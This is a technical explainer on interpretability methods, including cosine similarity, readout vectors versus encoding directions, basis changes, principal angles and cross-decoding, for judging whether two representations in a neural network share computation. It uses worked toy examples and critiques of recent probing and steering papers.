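# Testing whether two representations in one neural network share computation: cosine similarity, cross-decoding, residualisation and CKA

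## What it means for two representations to share computation

Interpretability researchers record the numbers inside a neural network and look for quantities that a person can name, such as the sentiment of a text or the chance that an answer is right. They often find two quantities that look related. For example, a language model can state its confidence in words, and its answer probabilities also imply a confidence. The network may compute both from the same internal signal, from partly shared signals, or separately. To tell these cases apart, researchers use cosine similarity, cross-decoding (testing whether a decoder trained on one quantity predicts the other), residualisation (removing from one quantity what the other predicts) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). These measures need different inputs, and a high score on one does not support the same conclusion as a high score on another.

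Two quantities that should agree can differ. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths question that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, answered incorrectly. Its sampled answers agreed with one another, so the output looked certain, but the model's internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

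A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of d numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

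h(after layer ℓ) = h(before layer ℓ) + attention update + feed-forward update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each token position has its own residual stream, and an attention head at a given position reads from that position and all earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Specifying where an activation comes from therefore requires both a layer and a token position, which together are called a site.

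The additive design of the residual stream allows representations to share computation or stay separate. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds to a subspace of the stream stays there until another layer deletes it, so one early update can serve many later layers. But an attention head often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream can have thousands, so two heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. *Talking Heads* documents this kind of channel in two language models, where layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read.

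Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through the model and records the d-dimensional vector at one site for each input. These vectors form the rows of an n × d matrix X. A quantity of interest, such as the confidence the model stated on each input, is a separate column of n numbers.

The individual columns of X mean little. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so rotating the whole stream and rotating the maps to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream, or for subspaces, which are sets of directions. From here on, "representation" means either the activations at a site or the direction or subspace in them from which one can read a given quantity.

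The rotation argument does not quite hold in real models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. A few very large coordinates can dominate any score that sums over coordinates. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rescale every coordinate before fitting anything, partly to prevent this.

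### Readout vectors and encoding directions

The usual tool for finding a quantity in X is a probe, which *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines as a supervised model trained to find the best mapping between activations and features that the researcher has defined independently of the network. Most probes are linear. Their score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, written wᵀh (plus a constant), and the weight vector w is the readout vector. One reason to prefer linear probes comes from neuroscience. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that if a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron with access to enough of the pattern could read out the same information, although the decoder's success doesn't show that any neuron does.

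The encoding direction is the direction in which the activations move when the quantity changes. For a yes-or-no quantity, the simplest estimate is the mean activation on "yes" inputs minus the mean activation on "no" inputs.

The readout vector and the encoding direction coincide only in special cases. Consider a network with two coordinates and activations h = (q + n, n), where q is the quantity and n is noise, independent of each other and both with variance 1. The readout vector (1, −1) recovers q perfectly because the noise cancels, but a change in q moves the activations only along (1, 0). The second coordinate carries no information about q by itself, and its weight of −1 in the readout serves only to subtract the noise.

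A formula from Haufe and colleagues' work on brain imaging converts a readout vector into an encoding direction. Multiplying the readout vector by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, gives the activation pattern, which points along the encoding direction. Here Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ times (1, −1) gives the encoding direction, (1, 0). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the full formula for several quantities decoded together, which also includes the inverse covariance of the decoded scores. This factor is a single number when only one quantity is decoded, so it doesn't affect the direction, but it changes the direction when two correlated quantities are decoded. The pattern then describes how activations move when one quantity changes and the other stays fixed.

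Mehrafarin and Konstas found a large gap between readout vectors and activation patterns in two real models. They trained 150 probes (25 reasoning tasks, three layers, two models) to predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when pasted into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They compared vectors by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions. The activation pattern and the difference of class means pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The readout vector's cosine with the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Readout vectors were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two fits that agreed least. The median cosine between those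 two fits was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other for readout vectors, against 0.99 for patterns and mean differences. So two readout vectors for the same quantity can differ noticeably.

The distinction also matters for behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions in three models, ranging from a probe-like readout to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, which is added to the residual stream to change the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, at the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment,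 the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Anyone who reports that two representations "point the same way" should say which vectors they compared.

### Correlation, shared directions, shared mechanism

"These two quantities share computation" can mean that they correlate in the data, that they occupy the same directions in the activations, or that the same mechanism in the network produces or uses them. These claims are logically separate, but researchers regularly present evidence for one as evidence for another.

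The correlation between two representations depends on the inputs as well as the network. If a network stores A and B on separate axes at one site, they can still correlate at 0.5 because of the questions the researcher picked. A different set of questions might remove that correlation. Two representations can also be uncorrelated even though they are built from the same signals. For example, if s and a are independent signals of equal variance, s + a and s − a have zero correlation.

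Correlation also distorts probe results. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe can do well by identifying the word. Similarly, if A and B are correlated, a good probe score for B at a site may only reflect information about A.

Decoding accuracy alone does not settle claims about directions, which concern the layout of the activations. In wav2vec2-base, a speech model, Shen and colleagues could decode the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Those accuracies don't determine whether the two representations overlap. Other researchers, whom they cite, examined the geometry directly and found that speaker identity and phonetic information occupy orthogonal subspaces.

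Similar directions do not prove shared computation either. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles, reports three probes for constraint violations whose readout vectors have pairwise cosines of about 0.95, and suggests that they decode a shared violation direction. This is plausible, but the probes would also align to some extent if the different violations tended to occur on the same inputs, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Several maze probes in the same study reached 77.8–84.9% accuracy even though their directions were unstable, so a lack of alignment would also have been weak evidence against shared computation.

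A claim about mechanism concerns which attention heads and feed-forward layers write a signal into the residual stream, and which later ones read it. Two separate heads can write to the same axis, and two later layers can use a signal from one head for unrelated purposes. A linear probe can also add signals that the network never combines. Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier; *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) quotes Kriegeskorte and Douglas as writing that "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which reconstructs activations from features instead of the reverse, is also observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

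Cosine similarity, cross-decoding, residualisation and CKA are observational methods that mainly provide evidence about correlation and shared directions. To support a claim of shared mechanism, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation and seeing which outputs change.

### One set of activations or two

The choice of measure depends on what is being compared. The simplest case is two quantities at a single site. There is one activation matrix X and two target columns, and the two readout vectors are in the same d-dimensional space, so one can compare them entry by entry. CKA is of little use on the full activations here, because it scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, and there is only one set.

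The other situation involves two sets of activations, X₁ and X₂, from two sites or from one site under two conditions. The two sites might be the token where the model gives its answer and the later token where it states its confidence. If the same inputs went through both, the rows match, so row 12 of each matrix belongs to input 12. The columns may not match, because the model can encode the same information differently at another layer or position. CKA suits this situation because it only requires the rows to match. Comparing directions directly requires matching columns, though the rows can differ.

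Two conditions compared at one site share the same coordinates, but the rows of their activation matrices may not correspond. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran each question under a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and under one that asks for the bare answer, which pairs the data by question. But the reasoning run produced roughly 200 states per question and the direct run produced one, so the researcher still has to choose which states to pair. Across their 25 tasks, even the questions can't be paired, because a school maths problem has no counterpart among film recommendations. A probe trained on one task can still be tested on another, but a score that requires each row to represent the same input in both matrices can't be computed.

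When the columns do not match, researchers sometimes fit a linear map from one space to the other, as Sadeghi and Becker did between different models. The encoding direction and the readout vector again need different transformations. An encoding direction is a displacement, so it is multiplied by the map from the first space to the second. A readout vector acts on activations, so it must be multiplied by the transpose of the map fitted from the second space to the first. The same algebra applies to two sites in one model, and using the wrong rule can make a shared representation look like two separate ones.

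### An example with three signals

A toy case where the right answer is known makes it possible to check what each measure picks up. Let s, a and b be three independent signals, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let one site store each on an axis of its own:

h = (s, a, b)

Quantity A is s + a, and quantity B is s + b. For concreteness, A could be the confidence a model states and B the confidence its answer probabilities imply. Then s might be how familiar the question is, a some habit of wording that affects only the stated figure, and b something that affects only the probabilities, such as the number of ways to spell the answer. (These labels are invented and nothing in the arithmetic depends on them.)

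The readout vector for A is (1, 1, 0) and the one for B is (1, 0, 1). On an input with s = 1, a = −0.5 and b = 2, the activation is (1, −0.5, 2), so A is 0.5 and B is 3. A and B each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share only s. Their correlation is therefore 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

A and B share only s, which supplies half the variance of each; a occurs only in A and b only in B. A good measure should report partial overlap and ideally let us identify s as the common part. The example deliberately leaves the mechanism open. These numbers would be the same whether one attention head or five wrote s, and whether or not a later layer adds s to a.

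The example is simpler than a real model in that its signals are independent and have equal variance. The covariance matrix of h is therefore the identity, and multiplying a readout vector by it changes nothing. So for each quantity, the readout vector and the encoding direction coincide here, whereas they were far apart in the probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas.

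## Cosine similarity and why it needs a common layer and position

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine can also be negative, down to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths cancel out, so multiplying all of a probe's weights by ten does not change it. In the three-signal example, the readout vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a dot product of 1 and a length of √2 each, so their cosine is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

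The correlation between A and B is also 0.5, but correlation and cosine generally differ. The correlation between two probe scores is w_AᵀΣw_B divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the cosine when Σ is the identity matrix, which is true in the example but almost never in a real model.

### What counts as a high cosine

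The cosine between two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If u is the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squared coordinates of v add up to 1, and they all have the same average because v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each averages 1/d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and a cosine of 0.5 between A and B would be unremarkable if we did not already know how they were built. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016.

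In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) use this baseline for three models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. They treat any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance. That is right at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 dimensions 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations.

The bigger problem is that 1/√d assumes all directions are equally likely. Activations in a real model vary much more along some directions than others, and so do vectors estimated from them. For random vectors with covariance Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the variance were spread evenly over only 100 of 4,096 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.016. A safer baseline is the distribution of cosines obtained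 by repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting both vectors.

Estimation noise, by contrast, pulls cosines toward zero. A probe fitted to a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions recovers the true readout vector plus an error, and the errors of separate fits are roughly perpendicular. If two fits of the same probe on separate halves of the data have a cosine of 0.3, then two probes for identical quantities, fitted on samples of that size, should also reach only about 0.3. Dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two probes' split-half cosines corrects for this, so an observed 0.15 becomes 0.15/√(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas's readout vectors were unstable even though any two of their fits shared three quarters of the training data, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

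### How a change of basis affects the two kinds of vector

Suppose a later layer holds the same information in a different arrangement, with activations h′ = Mh for some invertible matrix M. Real layers are not linear, so M is at best an approximation. Moving h by v moves h′ by Mv, so an encoding direction v becomes Mv at the later layer.

A readout vector transforms differently because it must give the same score as before. The new vector w′ must satisfy w′ᵀMh = wᵀh for every h, so Mᵀw′ = w and therefore w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w.

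The two rules agree only if M equals its own inverse transpose, which makes M a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Rotations also preserve cosines. The dot product of Mu and Mv is uᵀMᵀMv, which equals uᵀv for every pair of vectors only if MᵀM is the identity. Scaling the whole space by one factor also preserves cosines, because the factor cancels. But even a rotation must act on both vectors to preserve their cosine, and in a comparison across layers it acts on only one.

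The three-signal example shows what then goes wrong. Let the next layer send (x, y, z) to (y, z, x), so that (s, a, b) becomes (a, b, s). The readout for A = s + a is now (1, 0, 1), and the readout for B = s + b is (0, 1, 1). Their cosine within the later layer is 0.5, the same as in the earlier one. Across the two layers the cosines are:

| | A, later layer | B, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| A, earlier layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
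| B, earlier layer | 1 | 0.5 |

The only cosine of 1 is between readouts of two different quantities, because the later readout for A happens to have the same entries as the earlier readout for B. A's own two readouts have a cosine of 0.5, even though they return the same number on every input. A coincidental cosine of 1 is easy to arrange in three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions a rotation unrelated to the probes would push all four cosines toward zero.

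Stretching an axis changes the cosine even between two directions in the same layer. Suppose the next layer keeps the axes but triples s, so that h′ = (3s, a, b). The readouts must undo the stretch, so they become (1/3, 1, 0) and (1/3, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.1. The encoding directions become (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.9. For a stretch by a factor k, the two cosines are 1/(1 + k²) and k²/(1 + k²), so varying k can produce any pair of positive numbers that add up to 1.

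Yet A and B are the same as before on every input, so their correlation is still 0.5. Whitening, which rescales the activations until Σ is the identity, returns the cosine to 0.5 for both kinds of vector, but only because the cosine is then the correlation of the scores. Like any correlation, it would change with the choice of questions. CKA avoids part of this problem because rotating either set of activations doesn't change its score.

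If we apply the rule for encoding directions to the readout (1, 1, 0), the threefold stretch turns it into (3, 1, 0). The correct later readout is (1/3, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.6, although both are supposed to be the readout for A.

Sadeghi and Becker needed both rules to move directions between language models of different widths, where M has no inverse. They used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on 12,800 neutral texts to fit one map from model 1 to model 2 and another map back:

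h₂ ≈ M₁₂h₁ + b and h₁ ≈ M₂₁h₂ + c

Encoding directions are mapped from the first representation to the second by M₁₂, while probes are mapped by the transpose of M₂₁. This is because substituting h₁ ≈ M₂₁h₂ + b into the score of a probe w gives wᵀh₁ ≈ (M₂₁ᵀw)ᵀh₂ plus a constant. In a control that restricted the map to a rotation, the two rules gave the same vector.

Probes moved in this way kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 pairings of models and concepts. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on texts about the concepts. A map between two layers of one model could fail in the same way, so a poor match after mapping is weak evidence that the representations differ.

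### Can directions at different depths be compared?

The algebra above does not determine how far M is from the identity between layers of a real transformer, and researchers handle this differently. Nguyen and colleagues consider directions at different depths comparable because the residual stream is additive. They measure chain-of-thought faithfulness by whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint the model received. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint toward a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, a hint about the grader or an unethical insider tip.

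For each type of hint, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of responses that did not mention the hint from the mean of those that did, using the layer that gave the best probe for mentioning it. In Gemma-3 12B, the Stanford, XML and insider-tip vectors came from layers 15, 12 and 41, and their pairwise cosines were between 0.49 and 0.82, at least 24 standard deviations above the 1/√d baseline. The grader vector came from layer 7, and its cosines with the other three were slightly negative, between −0.20 and −0.13.

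There is a real argument for the additive view of mean differences. If the mean difference at layer 15 is Δ, the mean difference at layer 41 is Δ + δ, where δ is the mean difference in what the layers in between added. If δ is much shorter than Δ, the cosine stays close to 1. If δ is perpendicular to Δ, the cosine falls to 0.71 when the two are equally long and to 0.32 when δ is three times as long. Δ is still present in full in each case, so a low cosine between depths doesn't necessarily mean that any layer removed or rotated it.

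The argument doesn't extend to readout vectors. Suppose an earlier layer stores q on its own axis, h = (q, 0), and a later layer adds noise n to both coordinates, giving (q + n, n) as in the first worked example. The encoding direction is (1, 0) at both layers. The readout changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise, and the cosine between the two readouts is 0.71.

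In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared directions that change how risk-seeking a model reports itself to be with directions that change how much risk it takes in a card game and a balloon-pumping game. They computed each cosine within a single layer, so the comparison does not rely on a shared space across layers, and then averaged the absolute values over layers and over four models. The two groups of directions were nearly perpendicular. Removing one group's directions left 92–102% of the other group's effect on its own outcome, so in this case an intervention backs up the low cosines.

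Averaging absolute cosines across layers can hide a strong match at a single layer. A cosine of 0.9 at one layer out of ten and 0 at the other nine averages to 0.09. Because absolute values can't cancel, random directions in d dimensions average about 0.8/√d instead of 0.

The high cosines that Nguyen and colleagues found between layers 12 and 41 give the additive view some support, because they are hard to explain if each layer uses an unrelated basis. But the vectors that failed to align with the others tended to come from layers 1 to 7. This could mean that the basis changes most in the early layers, or equally that those layers carry little information about whether the reasoning will mention a hint. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of layers was noisy. On GPQA, the set of science questions behind these comparisons, the best probes scored only 0.61 to 0.70, where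 0.5 is chance.

Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for the Stanford hint from three question sets. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from the BBH set came from layer 3, and its cosine with the layer-10 vector from MMLU, a general-knowledge set, was 0.04. Adding the BBH vector still made the model mention the hint more often on MMLU. They conclude from this that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. However, they added each vector at its own layer, so the effect of the BBH vector went through seven more layers before it reached layer 10. By then the effect may have pointed along the MMLU vector, and the cosine between the two original vectors can't rule this out.

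They also compared vectors for the four hints at one common layer and found much higher cosines, averaging 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. This increase doesn't by itself show that layer mismatch had hidden the alignment, because they also changed the method, building these vectors from templated responses. In Gemma-3 4B, the original XML and grader vectors came from adjacent layers, 32 and 33, and had a cosine of 0.05. The templated versions had a cosine of 0.95 at the common layer, 17. A one-layer gap is unlikely to explain a cosine as low as 0.05, so much of the increase probably comes from the templates.

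A low cosine is ambiguous even at a single layer. Nguyen and colleagues optimised two further vectors directly to produce the desired text, and found absolute cosines of at most 0.04 between these and the mean differences. They describe the effects of all the vectors as comparable. But on the questions for which they report these cosines, the mean difference raised the rate of mentioning by only 0.06 (margin of error 0.09), so there was little effect to compare. The evidence for comparable effects is stronger on MMLU, where all four methods raised the rate by 0.24 to 0.28.

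This suggests that a high cosine across layers is evidence of shared computation, but a low one is not evidence of difference. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that allow a rough test of this. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its decoder vector is the direction it contributes.

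Droste and colleagues studied the feed-forward update of layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They took 262,735 combinations of a feature in the stream before the update, a feature in the update and a feature in the stream after it. For each combination, they deleted the update feature and checked whether the feature after the update changed by at least two of its standard deviations. It did in 38,125 combinations, or 14.5%.

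When the update feature and the resulting feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more, the share was 70.2% (2,254 of 3,211), so a high cosine was good evidence of a causal link, though far from proof. The paper's counts imply a share of 13.8% for the remaining combinations, barely below the overall 14.5%, so a cosine below 0.7 gave almost no information about whether there was a link. In 88.0% of the strong effects, the update feature and the feature already in the stream both had cosines below 0.7 with the resulting feature.

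The result was weaker in Gemma-3 4B, where the test covered only the 30,000 top-ranked combinations. There, 53.6% of the strong effects had both cosines below 0.7, and ranking by the update feature's cosine recovered 68.2% of them.

The update is added directly to the stream, so it and the resulting feature are at the same depth. But cosine similarity ignores length, and a long update can change a feature a lot even when their cosine similarity is small. An autoencoder also uses a separate encoder vector to detect each feature. The effect of an update therefore depends on the product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, which a comparison of two decoder vectors doesn't measure.

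High cosines across layers also need checking, because a few coordinates with extreme values at every layer could align vectors that have nothing else in common. A researcher can compute the cosine across the same two layers for pairs of unrelated quantities. If these also reach 0.5, then a cosine of 0.5 between A and B is not evidence of sharing. In Gemma-3 4B, Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine of −0.84 between the grader vector from layer 33 and the insider-tip vector from layer 15, but declined to interpret it. Anyone who accepts their 0.82 as evidence of a shared direction also has to explain the −0.84.

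### Two positions at the same layer

The activations at two token positions in one layer pass through the same weights. If a later attention head reads direction v at the token where the model answers, it also reads v at the token where the model states its confidence. To that extent, the two positions share a coordinate system, but their activations can still differ in their means, their variances and the information they hold.

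Differences in mean activation matter most when researchers compute cosines between raw activations. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their average from each changes the cosine to −1. A difference of class means doesn't have this problem, because any offset common to both classes cancels.

A probe learns to cancel the noise at its own position, so its readout vector depends on the variances there. The readout vectors for a single quantity can therefore differ between the answer token and the confidence token even if the quantity's encoding direction is the same at both.

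Attention creates a more basic obstacle because a head transforms the activation h as it moves it from one position to another. The head multiplies h by two weight matrices, usually written W_V and W_O, and adds W_O W_V h at the destination, weighted by how strongly it attends. A direction v at the source therefore arrives as W_O W_V v. Suppose a head reads s from the first axis at the answer token and writes it to the third axis at the confidence token. The two encoding directions for s are then perpendicular, even though the later value is a copy of the earlier one.

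Information at one position can stay unchanged in the residual stream from layer to layer, but it can reach another position only through attention, which applies matrices like these. The additive argument for comparing layers therefore doesn't extend to comparing positions.

Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the choice of position and text can matter a lot. In their main experiment on sentiment, they computed directions at the end of a 120-word review excerpt but steered from the end of a different prompt, which was 24 words of review followed by "Overall, the experience was". In a control, they computed the directions on that second prompt, at the token where steering began. The effect of a probe-like direction, relative to that of the mean difference, fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in LLaMA, from 0.79 to 0.34 in Qwen and from 1.00 to 0.54 in Gemma. Their finding that the best sentiment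 probe steers about as well as the mean difference therefore depended heavily on the mismatch between where they computed the directions and where they steered. They point out that the control also used shorter texts, so position may not be the only cause.

### Near-zero cosines and the case for independent states

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) base a claim of independence on low cosine similarities between probes from different layers. They use "functional metacognition" to mean internal states that track a model's own situation. They consider six: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, the expertise of the audience, and whether the task is strict or open-ended, which they call intentionality.

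For each state, Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts that pose the same question under opposite framings. For example, one prompt warns that someone will score the answer, and its counterpart presents the question as a friend's casual request. They trained probes on the last prompt token at every layer of five models, kept the most accurate probe for each state, and computed the cosines between the probes they kept. The largest cosine was 0.25, and the averages were about 0.06 or lower. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent.

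However, the best layers differed. In Qwen3-14B, most of the probes came from layers 4 to 6, but the audience-expertise probe came from layer 18. Its cosines with the other five are at most 0.02 in absolute value. Either independence or a change of basis over a dozen layers would produce such values.

Some of the other cosines in that model are well above chance. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014. The evaluation awareness probe has a cosine of 0.25 with the intentionality probe and 0.16 with the perceived risk probe, about 18 and 11 standard deviations above zero. These overlaps are small, but if we take the cosines at face value, they are evidence against full independence.

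Cosines are also hard to interpret when the probes are weak. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe was right 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and its cosines with the other five probes are all 0.00. A probe that has learned nothing will be close to perpendicular to almost any other vector, so these zeros are uninformative, though Li and colleagues remark that the directions remain nearly orthogonal despite the lower accuracy. The layer-by-layer accuracies for this model and for Qwen3-235B are also all multiples of one seventh, which suggests test sets of about seven items, although the described split of 400 examples would give 80. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table of cosines covers only three of the six states.

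The mean differences give a different result from the probes. When Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis (which finds the axes that account for most of the variation) to the six mean differences, one component explained 68–97% of the variance, depending on the model. They attribute this component to a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argue that the probes find separate directions within that shared signal.

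That explanation doesn't fit the design well, because both prompts in a pair carry an added framing, and subtracting the means should cancel the effect of simply having one. Something else that differs within most pairs, such as formality or the expected length of the answer, could survive the subtraction. A dominant component also may not reflect anything the vectors share. For example, if six vectors are all perpendicular and one is ten times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 95% of their total squared length.

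If the shared signal is real, the stretched example reproduces the pattern even though A and B are not independent. When the layer multiplies s by about 5.7, the encoding directions of A and B have a cosine of 0.97 and their readouts have a cosine of 0.03, yet A and B still share half of their variance. Two quantities with a large common part could therefore produce nearly parallel mean differences and nearly perpendicular probes.

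Li and colleagues also added all six probe vectors to the residual stream at once and counted how many of six behavioural scores moved in the predicted direction. They stress that the count rose with size in the smaller Qwen models, from one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to five in the 30-billion-parameter model. But the total over all five models is 16 out of 30, and the number expected by chance is 15.

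All six probes are at least 95% accurate at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the comparison could have taken every vector from that layer with little loss of accuracy.

### From single directions to principal angles

A quantity may occupy several directions, for example when a researcher fits probes to a few related measures of confidence and keeps the subspace the probes span. Principal angles extend the cosine to this case. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of V do the same for the other, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest is the highest cosine between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the highest among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. When each subspace has only one direction, this gives the absolute value of the ordinary cosine.

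In the three-signal example, let one subspace be spanned by the directions for s and a, and the other by those for s and b. The cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0, so the subspaces share exactly one direction. The principal vectors with cosine 1 lie along s, which identifies it as the shared direction. The single cosine of 0.5 between A and B could result from either one fully shared part or a general partial overlap.

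Any two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, so the value of 1 was guaranteed and only the shared direction itself was informative. In general, subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space must share at least p + q − d independent directions whenever p + q is greater than d.

Angles between subspaces, like cosine similarity, depend on the choice of basis. If two subspaces at one layer share a direction, they still share one after any invertible matrix M acts on both, but all other angles can change unless M is a rotation. The researcher also has to decide whether to build the subspaces from readout vectors or encoding directions, since stretching the space affects the two differently.

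Large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the root mean square of the cosines is √(k/d), and the largest cosine is roughly twice that as long as k is much smaller than d. In 4,096 dimensions the approximate values are:

| Dimensions in each subspace | Root mean square cosine | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

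A largest cosine of 0.3 between two subspaces for confidence would therefore be surprising at k = 10 but not at k = 100. These values again assume that all directions are equally likely, so they understate the chance overlap in real activations. Shuffling the labels and rebuilding both subspaces at the same k gives a baseline that accounts for the uneven variance across directions.

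## Cross-decoding in both directions

Cross-decoding tests how well a probe for A predicts B, and how well a probe for B predicts A. Unlike cosine similarity, which only compares the two probe vectors, it applies the probes to data.

Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brain activity across conditions. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, use the example of people who either see or touch an apple or a banana. A researcher trains a classifier to tell the fruits apart from activity in a brain region during seeing, then tests it on activity during touching. If the classifier still works, the region probably represents the fruits similarly in both senses. Good decoding within each sense would not show this, because a region can contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for vision and touch. Kaplan and colleagues cite a study of the game rock,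 paper, scissors in which activity in one region distinguished the three gestures both when people made them and when they watched them, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other.

Cross-decoding can also compare different time points. Cichy and Teng (2017), in *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing*, describe training a classifier on brain signals at one time point and testing it at others. If the classifier still succeeds, this suggests that the representation is stable. In a transformer, the equivalent is to train a probe at one layer and test it at the others.

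### Frozen transfer and refitted decoding

Researchers use "cross-decoding" to mean two different tests. In frozen transfer, the researcher compares the output of the probe for A with B, without changing any of the probe's weights. This tests whether one readout works for both quantities. In refitted decoding, the researcher trains a new probe for B on the activations that carry A, which only tests whether those activations contain information about B.

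In the three-signal example, one site holds (s, a, b), with A = s + a and B = s + b. A new probe fitted for B at this site has weights (1, 0, 1) and predicts B perfectly. A new probe could also predict B perfectly if A and B shared no signal, so refitted decoding provides little evidence of sharing when both quantities are at one site.

The frozen probe for A returns s + a, which has a correlation of 0.5 with B. A common score for such predictions is

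R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the target's mean. The probe's error is a − b, which has variance 2. B also has variance 2, so R² is 0.

The correlation is 0.5 but R² is 0 because the probe's output varies too much given how weakly it correlates with B. Correlation ignores the scale and offset of the predictions, whereas R² and absolute error penalise errors in both. Halving the output reduces the mean squared error to 1.5 and raises R² to 0.25, the square of the correlation. This rescaling is a refit with one free parameter, so a report of frozen transfer should state whether the researcher rescaled the output.

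There is a more serious limitation. A perfect probe for A returns A, so its correlation with B is simply the correlation of A and B across the chosen questions. That correlation may come only from the choice of questions. Testing on inputs where the two quantities come apart avoids this. (The other option is to remove their correlation statistically, which is the purpose of residualisation.)

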